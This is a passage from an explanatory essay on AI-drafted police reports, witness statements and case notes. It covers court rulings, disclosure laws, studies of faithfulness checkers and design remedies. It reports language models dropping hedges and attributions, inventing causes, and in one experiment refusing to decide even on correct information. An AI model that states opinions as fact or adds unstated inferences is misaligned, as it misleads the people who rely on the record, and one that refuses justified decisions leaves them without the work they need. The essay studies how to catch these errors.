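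There is much less evidence on quality. According to Mustafa and Husain, evaluations of audio tools for body-camera footage have measured adoption and time saved, but none checked whether each reported event appears in the recording or whether each statement is attributed to the right speaker. Two US police departments routinely used a related system that analyses body-camera audio, although nobody had assessed its accuracy. So we don't know how often Draft One reports contain unsupported characterisations, or whether officers write more of them without the tool.

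In September 2024, the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police agencies that it would not accept report narratives produced with the help of AI. The office worried that officers would miss errors in reports they must certify as true. A defence lawyer who finds one such error can use it to attack the officer's credibility on everything else, so prosecutors have reason to be cautious even if errors are rare.

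### The immigration agent who used ChatGPT

The best-known example of a general chatbot being used to draft a police report comes from *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*. Journalists, protesters and clergy had sued over federal agents' use of force during immigration operations around Chicago. On 20 November 2025, US District Judge Sara Ellis published a 233-page opinion explaining why she had restricted that use of force. In a footnote, she described body-camera footage from 3 October in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to compile a narrative for a report.

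A short sentence and some photographs are a much poorer source than a full recording. They might show that a crowd was present, but not what happened between the pictures or what the agent was thinking. ChatGPT would have to leave those parts out or fill them in with what such reports usually say.

Ellis concluded that, to the extent that agents use ChatGPT for their use-of-force reports, this undermines their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) described this as a comment on "the practice of using ChatGPT to write use-of-force reports". "Practice" suggests a habit, but in the footnote Ellis identified one agent and wrote "at least one instance", so the story lost part of her hedge, as an AI-generated summary might.

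The opinion does not establish what ChatGPT wrote, whether the agent filed it, or how many other agents did the same. It also doesn't link any particular false statement to AI. Ellis found several reports that didn't match the footage:

- One agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile" on 26 September. The video showed them simply standing there when agents first used force.
- A report on 19 September said that a crowd threw objects "without provocation". The footage showed that the agents had used force first.
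- Agents wrote that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them on 12 October. The video showed agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside.

The first two incidents happened before the recorded use of ChatGPT. Agents could have used it earlier off camera, but people also write phrases like "increasingly hostile" without AI. To find out whether AI makes reports worse, a police force would need to compare reports written with and without it against video of the incidents.

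Ellis also made harsh characterisations. She wrote that Gregory Bovino, a senior Border Patrol official, "appeared evasive" over three days of questioning. But readers know the judgement is hers and can check her reasons. For example, she cites his denial that he had used force on a man, although a video showed him tackling the man.

The findings no longer have legal force. The case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* records that an appeals court suspended the injunction the day before Ellis published her reasons. She dismissed the case in January 2026 at the plaintiffs' request, and on 5 March the appeals court vacated both the injunction and her factual findings. Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026) reports that the majority called the injunction "overbroad" and wanted to stop the plaintiffs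 from reviving it by refiling the case, neither of which concerns ChatGPT. The footnote is still useful evidence that one agent tried drafting a report with ChatGPT, but no court can treat it as a precedent on AI-drafted reports.

### Laws on separating facts from assessments

Article 7 of EU Directive 2016/680, which covers personal data in law enforcement, requires member states to ensure that police and other authorities distinguish, as far as possible, data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. Section 38 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 places the same duty on police forces and other law enforcement bodies. A recital in the directive adds that, in judicial proceedings, a record of a statement is accurate if the person made the statement, whether or not the statement is true.

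"Officer Lee said that the driver was reaching for a gun" can be an accurate record of her statement even if the driver was reaching for his phone. Without "Officer Lee said that", the sentence presents her assessment as a fact.

It is less clear how the rule applies to a guess generated by a model. If a model writes "The driver became agitated" and the recording doesn't support it, the statement is neither a fact nor a person's assessment. It seems sensible to treat such a statement as fact-based only once an officer confirms it from what she saw. If she signs the report without having noticed the behaviour, it has the same fault as a medical note in which a doctor has signed a scribe's guess. No reported decision appears to have applied Article 7 or section 38 to an AI-drafted police report.

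California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to disclose when an officer has used AI to write all or part of an official report. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it processed.

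The most useful requirement is to keep the AI draft, because comparing it with the final report shows who introduced a judgement, though not whether the judgement is fair. Suppose the final report calls a driver "hostile". If the draft said only that he raised his voice, the officer added the judgement and can explain it. If "hostile" was already in the draft, the defence can ask what the officer saw that justified leaving it in.

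Axon's *Draft One User Guide* says administrators can generate an audit trail showing when someone used the tool for a given report. EFF nevertheless concluded in July 2025 that there was "no meaningful way to audit" its use. Both can be right, because a record that an officer used Draft One doesn't show which words came from it. SB 524 doesn't require officers to mark facts and judgements separately, and no published ruling seems to have applied the law to a disputed report.

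### Witness statements in the witness's own words

England and Wales have a stricter rule for witness statements in civil cases, which must be in the witness's own words if practicable. In the business courts, Practice Direction 57AC also discourages leading questions. It lets a lawyer draft the statement, but the content must not go beyond the record of what the witness said. If a witness told her lawyer "He moved towards me", the statement shouldn't say "He approached me aggressively", whoever suggests the change.

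A judge has applied this rule to statements that went through ChatGPT. The law firm CMS describes the case, *Godwin v Godwin*, a 2026 High Court dispute between two brothers over their father's remains. One brother and his former wife said in their statements that a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT, had helped with grammar, spelling and presentation. They said they had written the first drafts and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words. The court didn't have those drafts, and the judge could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase "digital assistant".

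He did not find that the tool had changed the witnesses' evidence, and he did not exclude it. He treated it cautiously because he couldn't be sure the words were theirs. The question would have been much easier to settle if the witnesses had kept their drafts and shown them to the court, which is another argument for California's approach.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed going further in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026). A lawyer who helps to prepare any trial witness statement would have to declare that nobody had used AI to generate its content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Changing "I think it was about ten" to "It was ten o'clock", for example, would strengthen the evidence.

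The proposal treats transcription as an administrative use that needs no declaration. This is convenient for lawyers but also a weak point, because errors can enter the transcript before anyone starts drafting. The council itself notes that no rule requires lawyers to check an automatic transcript. It adds that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless lawyers are required to keep notes or audio of the interview.

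CMS reports that the Law Society and the Bar Council, which represent solicitors and barristers, both support the declaration. Others who responded were less sure that witness statements need a new rule. According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*, the council accepted in a later update that many of the concerns aren't new, and that cross-examination and existing duties might be enough. This is fair, since lawyers were polishing witnesses' words long before ChatGPT. But a witness who pasted her draft into a chatbot may not notice that it changed "moved" to "lunged", whereas a lawyer who made that change should be able to explain it.

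Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* dates that update to 30 June 2026. Legal Futures expected the final report later in the year, but the council's project page lists only the interim one, so the declaration remains a proposal. New South Wales already has a similar rule requiring affidavits and witness statements to state that AI was not used to generate their content.

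None of the English proposals covers statements that police take in criminal investigations. *Responsible AI in criminal justice (2026)* lists transcribing and translating interviews with victims and witnesses among the possible uses of language models in UK policing. The criminal courts have so far dealt instead with witnesses' own use of AI. In *R v FGD*, decided in June 2026, the main witness in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for questioning. The witness's phone held a summary of what they remembered, followed by mock cross-examination questions with suggested answers. Reed Smith reports that the Court of Appeal treated this as impermissible coaching.

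Legal Futures explains that the Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's decision to halt the case. The witness had recorded their main evidence with the police long before using AI, and the jury could see the AI documents or an agreed summary. The court suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate such uses of AI.

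## Detecting and preventing the errors

People who check a summary usually ask whether the source supports each sentence. If they ask only that, they can miss fact-opinion confusion, because a summary can repeat an opinion almost word for word without saying whose it is. Reviewers also need to ask whether the summary presents each claim the same way the source does, as fact or as opinion.

### A check in four steps

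1. Split the summary into single claims. "Dana missed two appointments because she was exhausted" contains two, one about the absences and one about their cause.
2. Find the passage in the source that comes closest to each claim.
3. Test entailment. If the passage is true, must the claim be true?
4. Compare the claim's status in the summary with its status in the source. Who made it, how sure were they, and did they see it, hear it, conclude it or judge it?

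The table applies these steps to two sentences from Dana's case:

| Step | An attributed opinion | An inference |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the summary | Dana has stopped trying | Dana missed the appointments because she was exhausted |
| Closest passage | Dana says that her sister thinks she has stopped trying | Dana says that she missed two appointments and sleeps about four hours a night |
| Does the passage entail the claim? | No, the sister could be wrong | No, something else could have kept Dana at home |
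| Does it make the claim plausible? | Yes | Yes |
| Status in the conversation | The sister's opinion, passed on by Dana | Nobody said it |
| Status in the summary | Fact | Fact |
| Repair | Dana said that her sister thinks she has stopped trying | Dana gave no reason for missing the appointments |

The fourth step is needed because people and programs often check only whether the passage supports a claim, not whether it entails it. Both claims fail a strict entailment test but can pass this looser one, because the sister's opinion contains the words "stopped trying" and four hours of sleep makes exhaustion likely. The fourth step catches both errors and shows how to correct them. The opinion has to be attributed to the sister. The inference about exhaustion has to be removed because nobody in the conversation made it, unless the caseworker wants to adopt it as her own.

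A strict test can also pass a bad sentence. Suppose a previous caseworker wrote "Dana is not motivated" in the source note, and the summary repeats the sentence unchanged. An entailment test takes the source as true, and any sentence entails itself, so the claim passes even though the reader can't tell that it is one caseworker's opinion.

To catch a slanted selection of facts, the reviewer has to go through the source and ask what the summary should have included.

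The first step is worth the trouble because people judge whole summaries leniently. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections in which people had given each summary a single verdict, and used five language models to judge every sentence separately. On two collections, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence judgments more closely than the worst one for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five.

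The models also make mistakes, so an annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had approved. The annotator agreed with the models on 61. Some of these errors were only stray web-page text, but others were overstatements and wrong attributions.

### What automatic checkers miss

Recent language models are fairly good at finding unsupported sentences. In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages found 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 53% to 66% for four models trained for this task. Tamber and colleagues report 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini, but that model was given human-labelled examples for each article, which no clinic or council would have.

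The 83.6% figure is less reassuring for inferences because it excludes "out-dependent" sentences, which depend on outside knowledge. The models were poor at identifying these and labelled most of them faithful.

We can learn little about opinions from the figure either. Ding and colleagues told annotators to treat quotations and citations from a clear source as reliable, so a summary could state their content as fact. That rule would allow "Dana has stopped trying", because the conversation identifies her sister as the source. The researchers based the rule on how people read academic papers, and it suits a cited measurement much better than a relative's opinion.

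Some checkers lose the distinction between fact and opinion before they compare claims. The short claims that Anghinoni and Sanchez compare don't include the speaker or any hedge. "Dana's sister thinks she has stopped trying" and "Dana has stopped trying" would probably both become something like "Dana, unmotivated", and so match perfectly.

Some methods don't check whether a summary presents opinions as facts. In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model rates a summary for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then rewrites it to fix the weak points. People preferred the rewritten version in 89% of cases. But the accuracy rating is based only on whether the summary contains the same information as the original, so a rewrite could score well even if it dropped a phrase like "her sister thinks" and stated the sister's opinion as fact.

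The grading instructions in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) count a summary as faithful only if it keeps the claim's "epistemic strength", meaning how firmly the source asserts it. Graders mainly judge whether the summary changed, weakened, corrected or avoided the claim. Strengthening is not listed separately and would have to count as a change, which is a curious omission given how often models drop hedges.

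Asking a model whether a text is misleading doesn't reliably catch these errors. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave two models 44 notes stored by AI memory systems, along with the notes' sources. A person had judged 20 of the notes misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of these and the newer Sonnet 5 missed 10, often explaining that the note kept the "core fact". Haiku scored 92% on a separate set whose sources expressed doubt in deliberately unusual ways, but it did much worse on the ordinary cases, which are the ones a busy reader is likely to believe.

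Kwon got better results with a narrower question. The model saw one sentence at a time and was asked only whether it contained a hedge or an attribution, and which words showed this. A program could then compare the answers for the source and the summary. The model found 79% of hedged sentences and 60% of attributed ones, while searching for a list of typical words found 62% and 45%. When Kwon let the model raise new warnings about real notes, the three it raised were all wrong.

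Inferences were even harder to detect. For example, one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the stored note read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". A checker built to find content missing from the source caught only 8 of 27 invented or inferred claims like this one, and 6 of its 14 flags were false alarms. These numbers are small, and one person supplied all the labels.

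### How far people agree

Human judgements are the standard for all these tests, but people agree even less about certainty than about faithfulness. Min and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 0.58 on faithfulness. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked 129 people which text in a pair expressed its main finding with more certainty, and the participants' agreement was about 0.25 on the same scale.

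The two figures come from different tasks, and a five-point comparison leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question. Still, the figures suggest that the fourth step needs concrete questions. For example, "Does the sentence name the person who said this?" has a clearer answer than "Is this sentence too confident?"

One person's labels can also be inconsistent. When Kwon relabelled 40 stored notes without seeing the first labels, only 28 got the same label.

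Low agreement among human raters limits how much we can conclude from any automatic checker's score. Min and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 to 0.67 between models' faithfulness scores and people's, and some of the mismatch must come from inconsistency among the people. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the group's average view of certainty than a typical participant did, with a correlation of 0.47 for the model and 0.34 for the participant. A model can therefore reasonably stand in for one human rater, though a single rater isn't very reliable at this task.

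### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good checker produces many false alarms when the error is rare. Suppose that 6% of summaries contain fact-opinion confusion, about the rate of significant failures that the EBU found in AI answers about the news. Suppose also that a checker catches 80% of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. For 1,000 summaries, the results would be:

| | Contain the error | Sound | Total |
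|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 94 | 142 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 846 | 858 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Of the 142 flags, 48 are correct, or about 34%. The checker is still useful, because a flagged summary is far more likely than average to contain the error, and only 1.4% of unflagged summaries do. But automatically rewriting every flagged summary would change 94 sound ones to repair 48 bad ones. Staff who find that two out of three warnings are false may also stop reading them.

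The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the error is. If 24% of summaries had a problem, which is the EBU's figure when minor issues are included, about 72% of the same checker's flags would be correct. If only 1% had a problem, about 7% would be.

Checking a summary claim by claim makes false alarms more likely. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, about 65% of sound summaries with ten claims will get at least one flag. To limit false alarms to 10% of these summaries, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1% of sound claims.

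Kwon found this problem in business email. A program checked for lost hedges, attributions and similar changes, and 34% of its flags were correct. In most of the other cases, the missing words made little difference because nobody disputed the claim.

Reviewers can use a checker to identify sentences they don't need to read closely. Ding and colleagues tried this by accepting only the sentences that a model labelled as explicitly stated in the source. With GPT-5 and web pages, they accepted over 60% of sentences, and under 4% of those were unfaithful. A reviewer could concentrate on the rest, but because of the rule on quotations, "Dana has stopped trying" might be among the accepted sentences.

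### Instructions to the model

The easiest way to prevent errors is to tell the model what the record requires. Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite scientific findings and tested the effect of adding three instructions: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty. Together, these cut the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. For newspaper-style rewrites, the share fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

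The instruction about certainty also removed most of the bias towards overstatement, so the models then made claims too weak about as often as too strong. That is better on average for someone who reads many summaries, but it doesn't help a patient whose summary says "definite" where the original said "possible". As a rough comparison, 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about the findings changed the certainty by the same measure, though those writers may have had other information and other aims.

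For records, an instruction can address specific errors: "Say who made each claim. Keep words such as 'may' and 'thinks'. Give a reason, motive or diagnosis only if someone in the conversation gave it, and otherwise write 'not stated'." A reviewer can use the transcript to check whether the record follows each rule. Belem and colleagues didn't test instructions about attribution or inference, so it's still unclear how well they would work.

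It also helps to write each new version from the original source. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five, each made from the one before. A council that turns a transcript into a note, the note into an assessment and the assessment into a letter is also writing each version from the last. It would be safer to draft each document from the transcript.

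### Separate fields for observation, report and judgement

A form can ask for the status of a claim directly. Part of Dana's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed by the caseworker | Dana gave no reason when asked about the appointments |
| Reported, and by whom | Dana said that her sister thinks she has stopped trying |
| Caseworker's judgement | Left blank for the caseworker |

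The best evidence for labelled fields comes from *Explicit, Not Longer*, in which Kwon found that they preserved doubts and sources better than bracketed remarks did. A repeat of the experiment, with the prediction fixed in advance, gave almost the same result. In a small trial, a model asked to put lost doubts back into ordinary sentences repaired eight of ten notes, but the next round of compression undid the repairs.

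For the seven claims on which sources disagreed, fields helped less on one model and not at all on the other. With a single "source" box, the writer has to combine two people's accounts in one phrase, so if Dana and her sister disagree about why Dana missed the appointments, each account needs its own entry.

A label also has to influence the record's next reader, which may increasingly be another model. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five models decide whether to give someone access to a system, using a stored note that wrongly described her as an administrator. Marking the note as unverified reduced wrong approvals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 77% to 18%, but made no difference to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5.

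In a related test, tentative wording in the claim itself worked better than attribution alone. Models told "Alice's clearance is admin" wrongly approved 81% of requests. When told "Alice is probably an admin", two models wrongly approved none and the others 24% to 40%. Four of the five models treated "a user states" almost exactly like a plain assertion. The scenarios were constructed and the models somewhat older, so the percentages don't apply to real records, but the results suggest keeping "thinks" and "may" in the sentence even when a separate field records the same information.

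### Links to the recording and blank assessments

Some tools could link each sentence of a draft to the moment in the recording that supports it. The reviewer would then not have to search for the evidence, which Ding and colleagues found to be the slowest part of the work. They built a tool that highlighted the relevant passages for their annotators but didn't measure how much it helped.

A link to the source works best against inventions, because an invented sentence, such as one about sleeping tablets, would have no passage to link to. It is weaker against lost attribution. "Dana has stopped trying" would link to a moment when someone really does say those words, and a hurried reviewer might take that as confirmation. Kwon's results give reason for concern, because one model judge quoted the source in 89 of 90 cases yet still approved many notes that left out who was speaking or how unsure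 they were. The link should therefore come with the speaker's name and enough of the conversation to show whose opinion it was.

Leaving the assessment field blank is the surest way to stop a model from writing an assessment that nobody made. The doctor or social worker then has to write the assessment, so the judgement in the record belongs to the person who signs it. No study described here has compared blank and pre-filled assessment fields. The argument for blank fields rests partly on what happens when people review a suggestion instead of writing their own.

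### What reviewers notice

Min and colleagues examined UniSumEval, an earlier collection of summaries whose annotators had seen one model's verdict before giving their own. Two specialists relabelled a sample of the sentences. Where the annotators had been wrong, they had agreed with the model 95% of the time. This is consistent with the annotators deferring to the model but doesn't prove that they did, because some sentences probably mislead both people and models.

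Min and colleagues showed their annotators arguments for and against each sentence. These annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 80% for the earlier collection. The summaries and annotators also differed, so the new method may not account for all of the improvement.

Like the earlier annotators, a doctor who reviews a scribe's draft sees one suggested answer and no argument against it. Unlike them, she was present at the visit, but she has less time. The study at the University of California, Davis, doesn't show how many errors its doctors overlooked, because nobody independently checked each note.

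An employer could test whether staff catch these errors by planting known ones in practice drafts and counting how many they correct. The planted errors should include a missing attribution, such as "her sister thinks", and a plausible cause that nobody stated, as well as a wrong drug. If they were all like the wrong drug, the test would measure only whether staff can spot invented details. An organisation that keeps the model's first drafts, as California now requires for police reports, could also check which judgements in its real records came from the model.

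### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec allow models to summarise, translate or edit text that a user supplies, even if the content is sensitive. That rule covers which texts a model may work on and doesn't address whether a summary must attribute each claim to whoever made it. Other parts of the Model Spec tell models to take an objective point of view by default, express uncertainty where it matters and avoid sycophancy.

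Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not express more confidence than it has, and should not deliberately create a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements. By default, Claude should also keep its opinions on divisive political topics to itself.

These rules fit summaries awkwardly. The constitution applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions, meaning claims that Claude itself puts forward as true. "Dana has stopped trying" might be Claude's own claim or a report of what the conversation contained, and without attribution the reader can't tell which. The rule on false impressions covers deliberate ones, but a model may add "because she was exhausted" only to make the sentence read well. A more direct rule would require a summary to mark anything the source doesn't state.

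### What literal records cost

Attribution adds length. "Dana has stopped trying" has four words, while the accurate version, "Dana said that her sister thinks she has stopped trying", has ten. Over a long assessment, the extra words could bury the important points and discourage people from finishing the record. A heading such as "Dana's account" can attribute a whole paragraph in two words, as long as the paragraph contains only what Dana said.

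Some attributions aren't worth keeping. When Kwon ran the *FACTWASH* program on a collection of mostly news summaries, it rejected 37.5% of the sentences that all three human annotators had accepted, partly because some summaries had dropped phrases like "according to the AP". A news digest can usually omit that phrase if nobody disputes the event. The speaker matters more when the claim is contested, the speaker has something to gain, or somebody will make a decision based on the claim.

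Too much caution can make a record useless. In the access experiment, Kwon also told the models not to trust the stored note. They stopped granting access wrongly, but refused to decide even when the note was correct. Similarly, a doctor who reads "possible" before every diagnosis can't tell which ones are confirmed.

The biggest drawback of a strictly literal record is the loss of synthesis. Dana's poor sleep may well explain her missed appointments, and a good colleague would point that out. A literal record leaves each reader to make the connection, and some won't. The model could instead write a question for the caseworker, outside the record: "Dana mentioned sleeping about four hours a night. Did you discuss whether this affected her attendance?" The caseworker can then ask Dana and record her answer.
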